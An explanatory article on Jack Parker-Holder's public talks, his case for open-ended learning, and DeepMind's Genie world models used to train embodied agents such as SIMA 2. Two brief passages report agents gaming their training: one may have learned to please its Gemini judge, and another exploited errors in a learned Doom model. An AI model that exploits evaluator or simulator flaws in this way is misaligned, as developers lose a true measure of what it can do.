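# Jack Parker-Holder's Public Talks and Interviews on Open-Endedness and World Models

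## Who is Jack Parker-Holder, and where has he set out his views?

Jack Parker-Holder is a British research scientist at the AI lab Google DeepMind. He works on world models, AI systems that predict how an environment will change in response to actions. In 2022 he started the project behind Genie, DeepMind's series of models that generate explorable virtual worlds. In podcasts, talks and press interviews since then, he has argued that AI agents become more general by training on an ever wider range of environments, and that generated worlds can supply those environments.

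### Career and current role

Parker-Holder studied mathematics at Exeter and then spent seven years in finance, as a quantitative researcher and a trader of exchange-traded funds at J.P. Morgan in New York, according to his biography at TWIML AI, a machine learning podcast that has interviewed him. He discovered machine learning research there, during a part-time master's degree at Columbia. He went on to a doctorate at Oxford under Stephen Roberts, with internships at the investment firm Aspect Capital and at FAIR London, part of Meta's AI research laboratory, where he worked with Tim Rocktäschel and Ed Grefenstette. SXSW London, a festival that listed him as a speaker in 2026, says his doctorate was on open-ended learning and his work at Meta was on automatic environment design. In automatic environment design, an algorithm, rather than a human designer, picks or builds the environments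 in which an agent trains.

The older TWIML AI biography lists him on DeepMind's Open-Endedness Team. By 2026, SXSW London described him as leading the World Models team, and in May 2026 the German technology site heise online gave his position as research lead in its interview *Like 2021 with LLMs*. In *Ask a Techspert*, an interview on Google's company blog, he said that he co-leads Genie with Shlomi Fruchter and that his part is mostly "dreaming up new capabilities" and then making sure there is a team and a plan to build them. Engadget reported in *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* (2025) that Fruchter is a research director.

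Other people have signed some of the recent announcements. Rivas and Kumar's *Genie 4 is now available* (2026), which announced subscriber access to the newest model, does not list Parker-Holder or Fruchter in its byline. But Diego Rivas is a product manager, and the post is about access to a product. The model's main page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, lists both Parker-Holder and Fruchter among the core contributors, so the byline is not evidence that either man's role has changed.

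### Open-endedness, world models and embodied agents

A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn. Cooking is an example, because cooks keep inventing dishes that a given person has never come across, and someone who knows the older dishes can usually work out how to make the new ones. Television static isn't open-ended, because every picture is new but there is nothing in it to learn. A multiplication table isn't either, because it contains nothing new once a child has learned it. In Parker-Holder's research, the things produced are mostly training environments, which change as the agent improves so that they stay difficult for it.

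Google's *Project Genie* defines a world model as a system that simulates how an environment evolves and how actions affect it. Fruchter's example in *Ask a Techspert* is a ball on the floor of a room. If the user walks into the ball, a good world model will show it rolling, even though no programmer wrote a rule about balls and no game engine runs in the background. A world model learns a representation of the world by predicting what happens next given a sequence of actions, which Fruchter compared to the way a language model learns a representation of language from the simple task of predicting the next word.

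Parker-Holder drew the same comparison for heise online, saying that Genie is closer to a language model than to a classic video model. Conventional video generators produce a whole clip at once, whereas Genie works autoregressively, producing each new frame from the frames and actions before it. When the user presses a key, the signal travels over the network to a cluster of TPUs (Google's AI chips), where the model computes the next frame and sends it back to the screen. This has to happen fast enough for the world to feel responsive, which he called "technically very demanding".

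Parker-Holder credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularising the term "world model", though he notes that many earlier papers covered the subject. His own later project, Genie, aimed at what he calls a "foundation" world model, one trained on broad data that can generate many different environments rather than just one game or place.

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that senses a chair leg and steers around it. The body can also be simulated. DeepMind's SIMA, for example, follows language instructions by controlling a character in 3D virtual worlds. When an embodied agent trains inside a world model, the agent chooses the actions and the world model generates what the agent sees next.

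### The Genie releases

Parker-Holder told the history of the Genie project in a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, a written interview from August 2025. In 2022 he and his colleagues were training agents in simulated environments by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The environments were not varied enough to make the agents as general as they wanted, so they set out to train a model that could generate more environments. Genie 1 learned from videos with no record of which buttons were pressed, so it had to infer the actions from the footage. The team trained one version on platform games and another on robotics data, and the work won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

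Google DeepMind (2024) announced Genie 2 that December. It used a larger dataset of 2D and 3D environments, and Parker-Holder described it as a bet that autoregressive generation could scale. Given an image, it could simulate smoke, mirrors, gravity and water, but it did not run in real time. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Genie 2* that there was "nothing we can play with". Parker-Holder then began working with Fruchter, who had co-led the video model Veo 2 and worked on GameNGen, a neural network that generates the game *Doom* as the player moves.

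In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced a system that generates worlds from a text prompt at 24 frames per second and responds in real time. The Decoder reported that a select group of researchers and creatives had access at first. Project Genie, an experimental prototype that runs on Genie 3, widened access. Google opened it on 29 January 2026, according to a copy of Wikipedia's *Genie (world model)* article on wikwiand-revamp.pages.dev. In May, Google added real places from Street View as starting points, initially in the United States. Rivas told heise online that users had kept typing requests such as "show me my hometown".

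The same interview listed moving people, ambient sound and 4K resolution as beyond the model's abilities, and Parker-Holder replied that the team had "pretty good ideas for the next few steps". Genie 4 came out five months later with realistic human movement and generated sound, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life*. 4K resolution has not followed. The version for software developers, which Google described in *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026), produces 720p worlds, the same resolution as Genie 3. Genie 4 also relies on Google's Gemini Omni to anchor the scene's appearance and behaviour, and on other Gemini models for reasoning that helps keep the scene coherent.

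Duration is harder to compare because the published figures measure different things. Engadget gave Genie 2 a theoretical limit of 60 seconds, but Parker-Holder said its worlds typically degraded after 20. The "few minutes" in the Genie 3 announcement refers to how long a world stays consistent, whereas Project Genie limited each session to 60 seconds until November 2026, when Google raised the cap to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). Genie 4 supports about a minute of continuous interaction. It therefore improved on Genie 3 in realism, sound and live editing, not session length.

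| Release | Date | What it could generate | For how long | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 | 2024 | 2D worlds in the style of platform games; robotics scenes from a separate model | No figure given | Research paper, no product | a16z speedrun; wikwiand-revamp.pages.dev |
| Genie 2 | 4 December 2024 | 3D worlds from an image, at 360p, not in real time | Up to 60 seconds in theory, typically about 20 | No public access | Engadget; a16z speedrun; Willison |
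| Genie 3 | 5 August 2025 | Real-time worlds from text, at 720p and 24 frames per second | A few minutes | Selected researchers and creatives | Parker-Holder and Fruchter; The Decoder |
| Project Genie | 29 January 2026 | Genie 3 worlds from text and images | 60 seconds per session; three minutes from November 2026 | Adult subscribers to Google AI Ultra in the US at launch | Google; overfeed.news |
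| Genie 4 | 28 October 2026 | More realistic worlds with sound, which users can edit by text as they explore | About a minute | Selected testers; from 18 November eligible AI Ultra subscribers, then developers | Google DeepMind; Gangwar; Rivas and Kumar |

### Talks and interviews

His main public appearances between 2022 and mid-2026 were these:

- 2022: *Generally Intelligent*, the podcast of the AI company Imbue. He was the only guest, shortly after joining DeepMind, and talked about open-endedness, evolving agents together with their environments, and learning with world models.
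- 2025: a keynote with Tim Rocktäschel at a workshop on world models at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The abstract at *Keynote #3 Tim Rocktäschel & Jack Parker-Holder* consists of the title of the first Genie paper.
- August 2025: a press briefing with Fruchter ahead of the Genie 3 announcement. Engadget covered it, as did the video channel AI Explained in *Genie 3*.
- 5 August 2025: Machine Learning Street Talk's *DeepMind Genie 3* (2025), a 58-minute interview with Fruchter on launch day.
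- August 2025: the written a16z speedrun interview, which he gave alone in the week after the launch. It covers the history of the project and the faults of Genie 3.
- 15 August 2025: a podcast of the investment firm a16z, with Fruchter. Midha, Mascorro and colleagues (2025), in *Google DeepMind Lead Researchers on Genie 3 & the Future of World-Building*, asked about the model's memory and its uses in games and robotics.
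- 19 August 2025: TWIML AI's *Genie 3* (2025), with Fruchter, on what defines a world model, the model's architecture, and the training of embodied agents.
- 22 August 2025: Google DeepMind's *Genie 3* (2025), an episode of the laboratory's own podcast in which Hannah Fry interviewed him and Fruchter about how Genie differs from video generators.
- Early 2026: Google's *Release Notes* podcast, with Fruchter and Rivas. The episode, *Project Genie*, includes demonstrations and discussion of hardware limits and robotics.
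- 25 February 2026: *Ask a Techspert*, with Fruchter, which Google (2026) published as an explanation of world models for general readers.
- 20 May 2026: a dinner on world models and embodied intelligence at AGI House, a community that hosts events for AI developers. He was one of several guests.
- May 2026: the heise online interview at Google I/O, the company's developer conference, with Rivas.
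- 2026: SXSW London, as a listed speaker.

Nine of these thirteen appearances accompanied a product announcement, six of them in the month Genie 3 launched. All thirteen predate Genie 4, so when he describes the current model's abilities, he means Genie 3 or an older model. The 2022 podcast is the best evidence of what he thought about open-ended learning independently of a launch, because he recorded it before there was any Genie model to promote.

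Many of the hosts had a stake in the subject's success. Google or DeepMind produced three of the interviews. The firm a16z produced two more and is an investor in World Labs, a start-up that also builds world models, as the speedrun newsletter discloses in a footnote. Machine Learning Street Talk is independent and described its episode as unsponsored, but it recorded at DeepMind's offices by invitation, and its host called Genie 3 the most mind-blowing technology he had ever seen. These ties don't make Parker-Holder's technical statements wrong, but they do mean that few of the interviewers had much reason to press him, and that the faults he volunteers deserve more weight than the applications he hopes for. For example, he told a16z speedrun that Genie 3 did less well on more dynamic scenes, where it tended to produce less motion.

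Complete texts are available for only three of the interviews: a16z speedrun, *Ask a Techspert* and heise online. Imbue's page for the 2022 podcast has four quoted passages and a reading list. The hosts' pages for the other podcasts give a summary or a list of chapters. For the AGI House dinner and SXSW London, there is little beyond the fact that he was scheduled to appear.

Joint appearances also make it hard to tell who said what, though *Ask a Techspert* labels every answer with a name. AI Explained paraphrases the press briefing from memory and attributes a single answer to "both lead authors" on the important question of whether agents trained in an inaccurate simulation could ever be reliable. Heise online credits some judgments only to the team, including the remark that world models are now where language models were in 2021. Its English article is translated from German, so even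 the quotations may not be Parker-Holder's exact words.

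## Why does he expect open-ended learning to lead to general intelligence?

On a podcast in 2022, Parker-Holder argued that an agent becomes more general by learning to handle a widening range of problems. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024), which he co-wrote as the third of eight authors, formally defined open-endedness and made a stronger claim for it. By the launch of Genie 3 in August 2025, he was applying the argument mainly to embodied agents.

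### The 2022 argument

The quoted passages in Imbue's *Jack Parker-Holder, DeepMind* (2022) contain the argument in a compressed form. It has four steps:

1. Machine learning models seem to have done better every time researchers gave them more of a chance to learn things for themselves.
2. Training can therefore start with a simple problem, and the range of problems can expand over time towards all possible problems.
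3. Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's, refer to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a well-known definition of this kind in 2007.
4. An open-ended process of this sort could therefore eventually produce "at least an increased form of generality".

He is cautious about calling the result of open-ended learning AGI. He said some people might, but that he regards AGI as a "binary label" for something continuous. On that view, he only has to show that a wider range of problems makes an agent more general, not that the process reaches human level. This also makes his claim hard to refute, since any gain in generality counts in its favour.

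Most of the difficulty is in the second step. A wider range of problems helps only if the agent can still learn to solve the new ones and they differ from the old ones in ways that matter. An agent trained in a million nearly identical mazes has not learned much about anything except mazes.

His own explanation of why variety matters was a comparison with finance. Investors can't expect to make money in every situation, he said, but they can try to make sure no conceivable scenario ruins them. Similarly, developers could draw scenarios from a generative world model and check that the agent doesn't "completely blow up" in any of them. This is a weaker goal than doing well everywhere. The comparison also shows that he already thought of world models as a source of training scenarios more than a year before the first Genie paper.

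He also defended using evolution to search for capable agents. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the network's internal numbers in small steps that reduce its error. Evolution instead makes random variations and keeps the ones that work. Parker-Holder conceded that evolved versions of today's networks might be worse, because gradient descent suits those networks so well. But evolution might find other kinds of network that gradient descent can't train, or suit other kinds of computer. He added that evolution has worked at a larger scale than any other method. If he meant biological evolution, that is good evidence that such a search can produce general intelligence, though weak evidence that anyone has the resources to repeat it.

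### Why the argument led to Genie

The second step needs a supply of new problems, and the Genie project began because there were too few varied environments to provide them. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that generating the environments with a model had been a "crazy idea". The team had seen progress in language models and text-to-image models, and thought video would come next, followed by interactive video.

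He didn't name the agents that had run short of environments, but AdA, a DeepMind agent whose 2023 paper he co-authored, illustrates the problem well. AdA trained in XLand2, a simulator that can produce 25 billion task variants by changing the layout of a 3D world and the rules of the game inside it. A program kept choosing the variants from which the agent could learn most. But Hughes and colleagues report that AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and size of the agent's neural network.

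POET, an earlier system by Rui Wang and colleagues, had a similar limit. It pairs each agent with a terrain, makes small random changes to the terrains, and sometimes moves an agent from one terrain to another. Agents that moved learned to cross terrains that direct training could not teach them to cross. But POET can vary only the features its programmers chose to make variable, so it runs out of challenges once its agents can cross every terrain it can build. A model that learns from video is limited by its training data and its accuracy rather than by a preset list of features.

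### The formal definition

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be pictures, environments, scientific papers or anything else. The observer uses the artifacts up to time t to predict the artifact at a later time T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the prediction is, and E is the average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

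**Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict than the ones before it.

**Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, the more of the sequence the observer has seen, the better the observer predicts any given later artifact.

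One of the paper's examples is a student who reads the papers of another research laboratory. To put numbers on it, suppose that the student has read the first t papers and that the error in predicting paper T is simply T − t:

| Papers read | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors grow from left to right because later papers are more surprising, so the laboratory meets the novelty condition. They shrink from top to bottom because each paper helps the student understand the next, so the laboratory also meets the learnability condition.

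A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition, even though every frame is different, because the definition averages over randomness. Once the viewer has learned that every pattern of dots is equally likely, no later frame is harder to predict than an earlier one. If someone keeps switching the television to a new channel, each with its own arbitrary random pattern, each switch can surprise the viewer. But the earlier channels contain no information about the next one, so watching for longer doesn't improve the viewer's predictions, and this television fails the learnability condition.

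Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft can be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, which would find nothing new in them. It also depends on the observer's memory. A person who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the definition of a derivative and then find the article on the chain rule harder, which violates the learnability condition.

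Since no experiment can run forever, the paper also allows for systems that are open-ended only up to a time limit. By that standard, AdA was open-ended for about a month.

### Is open-endedness essential for superhuman intelligence?

The paper's main thesis is that an artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), which can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues argue that individuals and societies build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, and that an ASI would have to outdo humans at this too.

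That conclusion follows from the definitions only if the tasks include making new discoveries indefinitely. The definition of ASI is about how well a system performs, whereas the definition of open-endedness is about whether its outputs keep surprising an observer. A system that beat every human at a very long list of tasks but never produced anything new would be superhuman on that list without being open-ended. Counting discovery among the tasks is reasonable, because humans make discoveries and a system that couldn't would be worse than humans at something important.

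Even with that premise, the learnability condition causes a problem. A superhuman system might make discoveries that no human could follow, and it would then stop being open-ended for human observers. The paper acknowledges this with the example of the average Go player, who at some point can no longer learn anything from the unusual style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. So the thesis holds for human observers only if the ASI keeps its work understandable to people. The paper makes this a design goal for reasons of safety and usefulness, but superhuman ability doesn't guarantee it.

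Open-endedness is not enough for generality either. The paper's first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that experts could learn from, but could only play Go. Even within Go, researchers have found strategies that beat copies of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. The authors write that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". The 2022 argument relied on the range of problems expanding towards all possible problems, but an open-ended process can still miss whole classes of problems.

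The paper also makes a more practical claim about foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, trained on broad data. A model trained on a fixed dataset is like the television showing static, because an observer who has learned the dataset will eventually find nothing new in the model's output. The paper predicted in 2024 that progress from scaling alone on passively collected data "will soon plateau", and recommended combining foundation models with open-ended methods so that the models gather new evidence as they learn.

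### Who decides what is interesting?

A world model could generate endless rooms that differ only in the colour of the wallpaper. Variety is useful for training only if it teaches the agent something, and someone or something has to choose that variety.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter discussed this problem in two of their August 2025 interviews. Hannah Fry's DeepMind podcast episode, *Genie 3*, has an almost 13-minute chapter called "Searching for interestingness". Machine Learning Street Talk spent about six minutes on open-endedness, human skill and creativity in writing prompts, and listed POET as a reference.

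Hughes and colleagues say that interestingness enters the formal definition through the loss, because the observer decides which features are worth predicting. The student who reads another laboratory's papers cares about a new method and ignores the font. An observer who cared about wallpaper could find the endless rooms open-ended. Leaving this choice to the observer makes the definition consistent, but the definition doesn't specify which loss an engineer should use.

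Choosing tasks that an agent can still learn from is not enough either. In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang and colleagues point out that countless learnable tasks are dull, such as minor variations on tasks the agent already knows. They propose using a foundation model to judge which tasks are interesting, since it has absorbed a sense of what interests people from human writing. This improved open-ended learning in their experiments. Hughes and colleagues adopt the same idea.

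More recent evidence suggests such a judge has limits. On Picbreeder, a website on the DeepMind podcast's reading list, people evolved pictures by repeatedly picking the ones they liked. Nobody set a goal, yet users arrived at recognisable faces, animals and vehicles. In 2026, Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* replaced the human users with AI agents. The agents also often noticed interesting patterns, but they were more likely than people to get stuck on them. The researchers don't fully understand what people do differently.

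Evolving pictures is very different from training robots, so the result may not apply to generated worlds. But it suggests that a model can filter out dull tasks more easily than it can guide a long search. In Project Genie, human users guide the search by writing prompts. The "unlimited curriculum" of training worlds that Parker-Holder and Fruchter promised in the *Genie 3* announcement would need far more prompts than people could write.

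### The narrower claim of 2025

At the press briefing for Genie 3, Parker-Holder described world models as central to reaching AGI, "specifically for embodied agents", because the real-world situations such agents face are especially hard to simulate (TechCrunch, *DeepMind reveals Genie 3, a world model that could be the key*, 2025). He also wrote on X that Genie 3 "could be the key missing piece for embodied AGI" (reproduced in The Express Tribune, *Google's Genie 3 brings AI closer to AGI with realistic world-building*).

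This claim is narrower than the one he made in 2022, when he spoke of all possible problems, but he never withdrew the broader one. The announcement he signed with Fruchter calls world models a stepping stone to AGI without restricting this to embodied agents. The change may also have come before 2025, since his undated biography at TWIML AI already mentions "embodied AGI" and the only Genie model it names is "Genie", without a version number.

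It makes sense to single out embodied agents because robots have nothing like the enormous supply of text that language models could learn from. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) explains the theory as a response to this shortage: there isn't enough real-world data to train robots for every situation, so simulated worlds would have to provide the rest.

Parker-Holder said he hoped for a "Move 37 moment", named after an unconventional move that AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He said embodied agents had not yet had one, meaning they could not yet take novel actions in the real world. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaGo could practise against itself and get a clear result from every game. A generated world also gives an agent somewhere to practise, but something else has to determine whether the agent succeeded.

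### The broader claim in 2026

The largest advances of 2026 came from systems built on language models rather than from agents trained in generated 3D worlds. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 that length was about an hour for the best public model, and it has risen quickly since.

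In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with evolutionary search, had already found a new way to multiply matrices. The method uses 48 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

These results count against any claim that AI needs generated worlds to become much more general. They also weaken the 2024 paper's remark that foundation models struggle to produce novel, correct solutions when the focus is narrow, although AlphaEvolve relied on evolutionary search as well as language models. The prediction of a plateau is harder to judge because it was about scaling on passively collected data alone, and developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on large collections of tasks, many with answers that a computer can check.

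A defender of the broader claim can reply that language models improved because their training became more open-ended. Hughes and colleagues listed reinforcement learning, self-improvement, automatically generated tasks and evolutionary search as ways to make foundation models open-ended. Some developers use such methods with language models. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *When AI Discovers The Next Transformer* (2026), Robert Lange of Sakana AI described Shinka Evolve, which combines language models with evolutionary algorithms to search for new programs.

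The reply is partly right, but it would prove too much if every use of reinforcement learning counted as open-ended. Lange usefully distinguished systems that improve solutions to a fixed problem from systems that develop new problems along with the solutions. He thinks real scientific progress needs the second kind. By his account, AlphaEvolve works on fixed problems, and people had posed the matrix problem long before. Its result shows that AI can make mathematical discoveries, but not that these require an open-ended process or that AI can keep finding worthwhile problems by itself.

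The 2022 argument holds up best if an "environment" can be a coding task or a mathematical problem as well as a 3D world, but Genie has no special role in that version. The case for Genie depends on the narrower claim about embodied agents. Progress in software and mathematics provides little evidence about that claim, because a computer can check a program or a proof far more easily than a robot can try out an action.

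Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, gave a separate invited talk at ICLR in 2025. That talk is evidence of his own views, not Parker-Holder's, unlike the workshop keynote that the conference listed under both their names.

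## How would generated worlds train embodied agents, and how far has this been shown?

An agent would practise in worlds that Genie generates until it could handle situations its developers never built by hand. DeepMind has tested agents in generated worlds since Genie 2. In 2025 it also trained an agent in Genie 3 worlds, and the agent improved, mainly at finding its way to things. Neither that work nor Google's page on Genie 4 reports a skill that an agent learned in a Genie world and then used on a real robot.

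### Learning actions from unlabelled video

To simulate actions, a model has to learn what each one changes, but Genie 1's training videos didn't record the players' button presses. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that this was "the big challenge" in using large video datasets.

Genie 1 got around it with latent actions, which are codes that a model infers by working out what changed between frames. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, the paper that Parker-Holder co-led, describe two networks that learn together:

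1. The encoder sees the frames so far and the next frame, and picks one of eight codes to stand for what happened between them.
2. The decoder sees the frames so far and the code, but not the next frame, which it has to reconstruct.

A choice among eight codes carries at most three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. But the decoder can predict most of the next frame, such as the background, from the earlier ones, so the code is most useful when it supplies what those frames can't, such as whether the character jumped or ran to the right. If the encoder picks code 5 for jumps in thousands of clips, choosing code 5 works like pressing a jump button.

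After training, the researchers discard both networks and keep the list of codes. The player chooses a code, and a separate model generates the next frame. The player has to learn what each code does, which the paper compares to learning the buttons on a new controller.

The training data was 30,000 hours of platform-game video. To check that the codes controlled the picture, the researchers generated clips once with codes inferred from real video and once with random codes. The inferred codes produced frames closer to the real ones. The method also worked on videos of robot arms, without using the recorded arm movements. A given code moved the arm in the same direction whatever the starting picture.

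A robot needs motor commands, so someone still has to match latent actions, which describe visible changes, to real controls. The paper's one test with an agent suggests that this can take few labelled examples. Genie's encoder inferred latent actions from videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, and a new agent learned to predict them. The researchers then translated these latent actions into button presses using a small set of samples labelled with the real actions. With only 200 such samples, the agent scored as well as one trained on the expert's true actions throughout.

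The agent learned by imitation from videos of CoinRun and was tested in CoinRun itself, so it did not practice in a generated world. Later researchers have tried to make latent action codes learned in one environment usable in another. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes one such attempt, AdaWorld.

### One training loop, in a warehouse

The Guardian's *Google outlines latest step towards creating artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported Google's suggestion that Genie 3 could train robots in virtual warehouses. Suppose that the task is to find a red toolbox. The full process would have eight steps:

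| Step | In the warehouse | Has DeepMind shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Create a world | From a prompt, Genie generates a view of tall shelves, a forklift and a red toolbox in the distance | Yes |
| Set a task | A person or a Gemini model tells the agent to go to the toolbox | Yes |
| Act | The agent looks at the current frame and moves forward | Yes |
| Generate the next frame | Genie shows the shelves slightly closer | Yes |
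| Judge the attempt | Another Gemini model watches the video and gives it a score | Yes |
| Update the agent | The agent trains on its scored attempts | Yes, mainly for navigation |
| Choose a harder world | The next warehouse has the toolbox hidden behind a pallet | No, the Genie 3 experiment used a prepared set of worlds |
| Use the skill | A robot finds a real toolbox in a real warehouse | No |

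The agent and Genie 3 repeat the third and fourth steps until the attempt ends. Genie 3 has no information about the goal, as the *Genie 3* announcement states, and would generate the view in the same way if the agent walked away from the toolbox.

The loop needs a separate judge because a generated world keeps no record of where every object is. In an ordinary video game, a program can check that record or read a message on the screen. In a generated world, success has to be judged from the images alone. They can show whether the agent reached the toolbox, but it would be much harder to tell from them whether the agent had gripped it firmly enough to lift it.

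### What the SIMA experiments found

The early experiments only tested an existing agent, SIMA. For the Genie 2 announcement, researchers generated a forest with two houses and told SIMA to open the red door or the blue one. They also sent SIMA behind a house to check whether Genie 2 kept the scene consistent. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that SIMA could solve simple tasks in these worlds, but DeepMind gave no success rate.

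The Genie 3 researchers gave the SIMA agent several goals in each generated world. TechCrunch reported that the goals in a warehouse included approaching a bright green trash compactor and walking to a packed red forklift, and that Parker-Holder said SIMA succeeded in all three cases. So an agent that had learned to navigate elsewhere could already find its way around a generated warehouse.

The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) reports the first training inside Genie worlds. SIMA 2 is a small Gemini model that the team trained further on human gameplay and then by reinforcement learning. It sees only the screen and controls the world with a keyboard and mouse. Without this extra training, the larger Gemini Pro model completed only 7.0% of the automatically scored tasks in the ten games and research environments where SIMA 2 trained. SIMA 2 came close to human players in many of them.

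SIMA 2 also performed better than the first SIMA in games it had not been trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the first SIMA. The team then tested SIMA 2 in realistic Genie 3 worlds, again without training it there, and found in a qualitative evaluation that it could navigate to particular places.

In the training experiments, one Gemini model set tasks, the Gemini-based agent SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 for completing the task without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 counted as success. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

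The team first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After repeated rounds of training on its own attempts, it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. In a second test, the task-setting model chose the practice tasks. The resulting agent got much further through the game, and built a shelter within an hour when people gave it instructions.

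The team used Genie 3 to generate urban worlds for training SIMA 2 and natural worlds for testing it. One training task was to find a lollipop in a candy store, and one test task was to reach a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. The trained agent also beat the original agent on most of the test tasks, so it had learned something more general than the layout of particular streets and shops.

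This is good evidence that the loop can work, but there is little of it, and the paper calls the experiment preliminary. A Gemini judge supplied the scores for training, and the reported gains are in points on the same kind of scale, so the agent may partly have learned to do what the judge scores highly. ASKA allowed an independent check, because anyone could see whether the shelter was there, but the Genie 3 experiment had no equivalent. It also compared the trained agent only with its earlier self, and an agent that had spent the same time practising in ordinary games might have improved as much.

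### Has anything reached a real robot?

The SIMA Team suggests that its agent might eventually control a physical robot through a keyboard and mouse, but did not try it. Steering a robot around a warehouse this way is plausible, but picking up a toolbox is much harder because the robot has to control its grip and respond to weight and friction, none of which SIMA 2 practised. The paper lists precise low-level actions as a remaining problem for the agent even in games.

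Google DeepMind lists training agents such as SIMA as a future application of Genie 4. Its page also describes an experiment with Gemini Robotics, the company's models for controlling robots. Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. In *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, Popular AI (2026) describes a version in which a humanoid robot plays checkers, and notes that this doesn't show how a robot trained this way would perform outside the simulation.

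The captions make this weaker evidence than the SIMA experiments. If a caption describes the robot picking up a piece, Genie 4 may show that happening because of the caption, whether or not any real motor command would have worked. In the SIMA experiments, the agent had to reach the lollipop through its own actions.

Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. Generated worlds would have to take less effort than collecting that data to be worth using for adaptation alone. They would be more valuable for situations that are rare or dangerous to stage, such as a shelf collapsing.

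### The Move 37 comparison

Parker-Holder has said that embodied agents have not yet had a "Move 37 moment", which is a much higher standard than reaching a mushroom. AlphaGo estimated that there was about a one in 10,000 chance of a human playing Move 37. In a warehouse, the equivalent might be an agent getting a toolbox down from a high shelf in a way no engineer had thought of. SIMA 2 learned to do things in Genie 3 that any person could do, so his remark still holds for the published Genie experiments.

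Surprising actions are also harder to trust in a generated world than in Go. AlphaGo practised under the exact rules of the match, but a world model only approximates the real world, so an agent that searches for unusual solutions may find solutions that depend on the model's errors.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in their 2018 paper. They trained an agent inside a learned model of a *Doom* level in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing but did not work in the actual game. When the researchers made the model's predictions more random, the trick became unreliable, and the agent learned to dodge in a way that carried over to the game. The result therefore also supports Parker-Holder's plan, because a skill learned in a generated world transferred. However, it transferred only to a simple game that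 the model had been built to imitate.

### Technical limits

The *Genie 3* announcement and Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page both list limitations, and several of them bear directly on training:

| Limit | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | An agent could perform only a narrow range directly | No longer on the list |
| Several agents | Hard to model their interactions | Still hard, including interactions with users |
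| Session length | A few minutes | About a minute |
| Consistency | Largely consistent for several minutes, with visual memory of up to a minute | Details and objects can drift, especially in long or heavily edited sessions |
| Real places | Not geographically accurate | Still not perfectly accurate |
| Text in the scene | Often legible only if the prompt includes it | The same |

Genie 4 seems to let agents perform more actions than Genie 3 did, though Google doesn't say how many. In Genie 3, a text prompt could make a box fall from a shelf, which is different from the agent knocking it down itself. Gangwar also reports more realistic physics and movement in Genie 4, which may help with the weak motion Parker-Holder noticed in Genie 3.

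Session length did not improve. An agent can learn simple skills from many short attempts, and some of the SIMA Team's tasks had time limits of only three seconds. TechCrunch's 2025 judgment that proper training would need hours of interaction is therefore too strong for such skills, but a one-minute session is too short for anything like the hour-long shelter test in ASKA.

Drift is probably the more serious problem. Suppose the agent sees the toolbox, goes around a shelf to avoid a forklift, and comes back to find the toolbox gone. It gets a low score even though it did the right thing, so it learns not to rely on its memory. Drift is hard to avoid in autoregressive generation because small errors accumulate from frame to frame.

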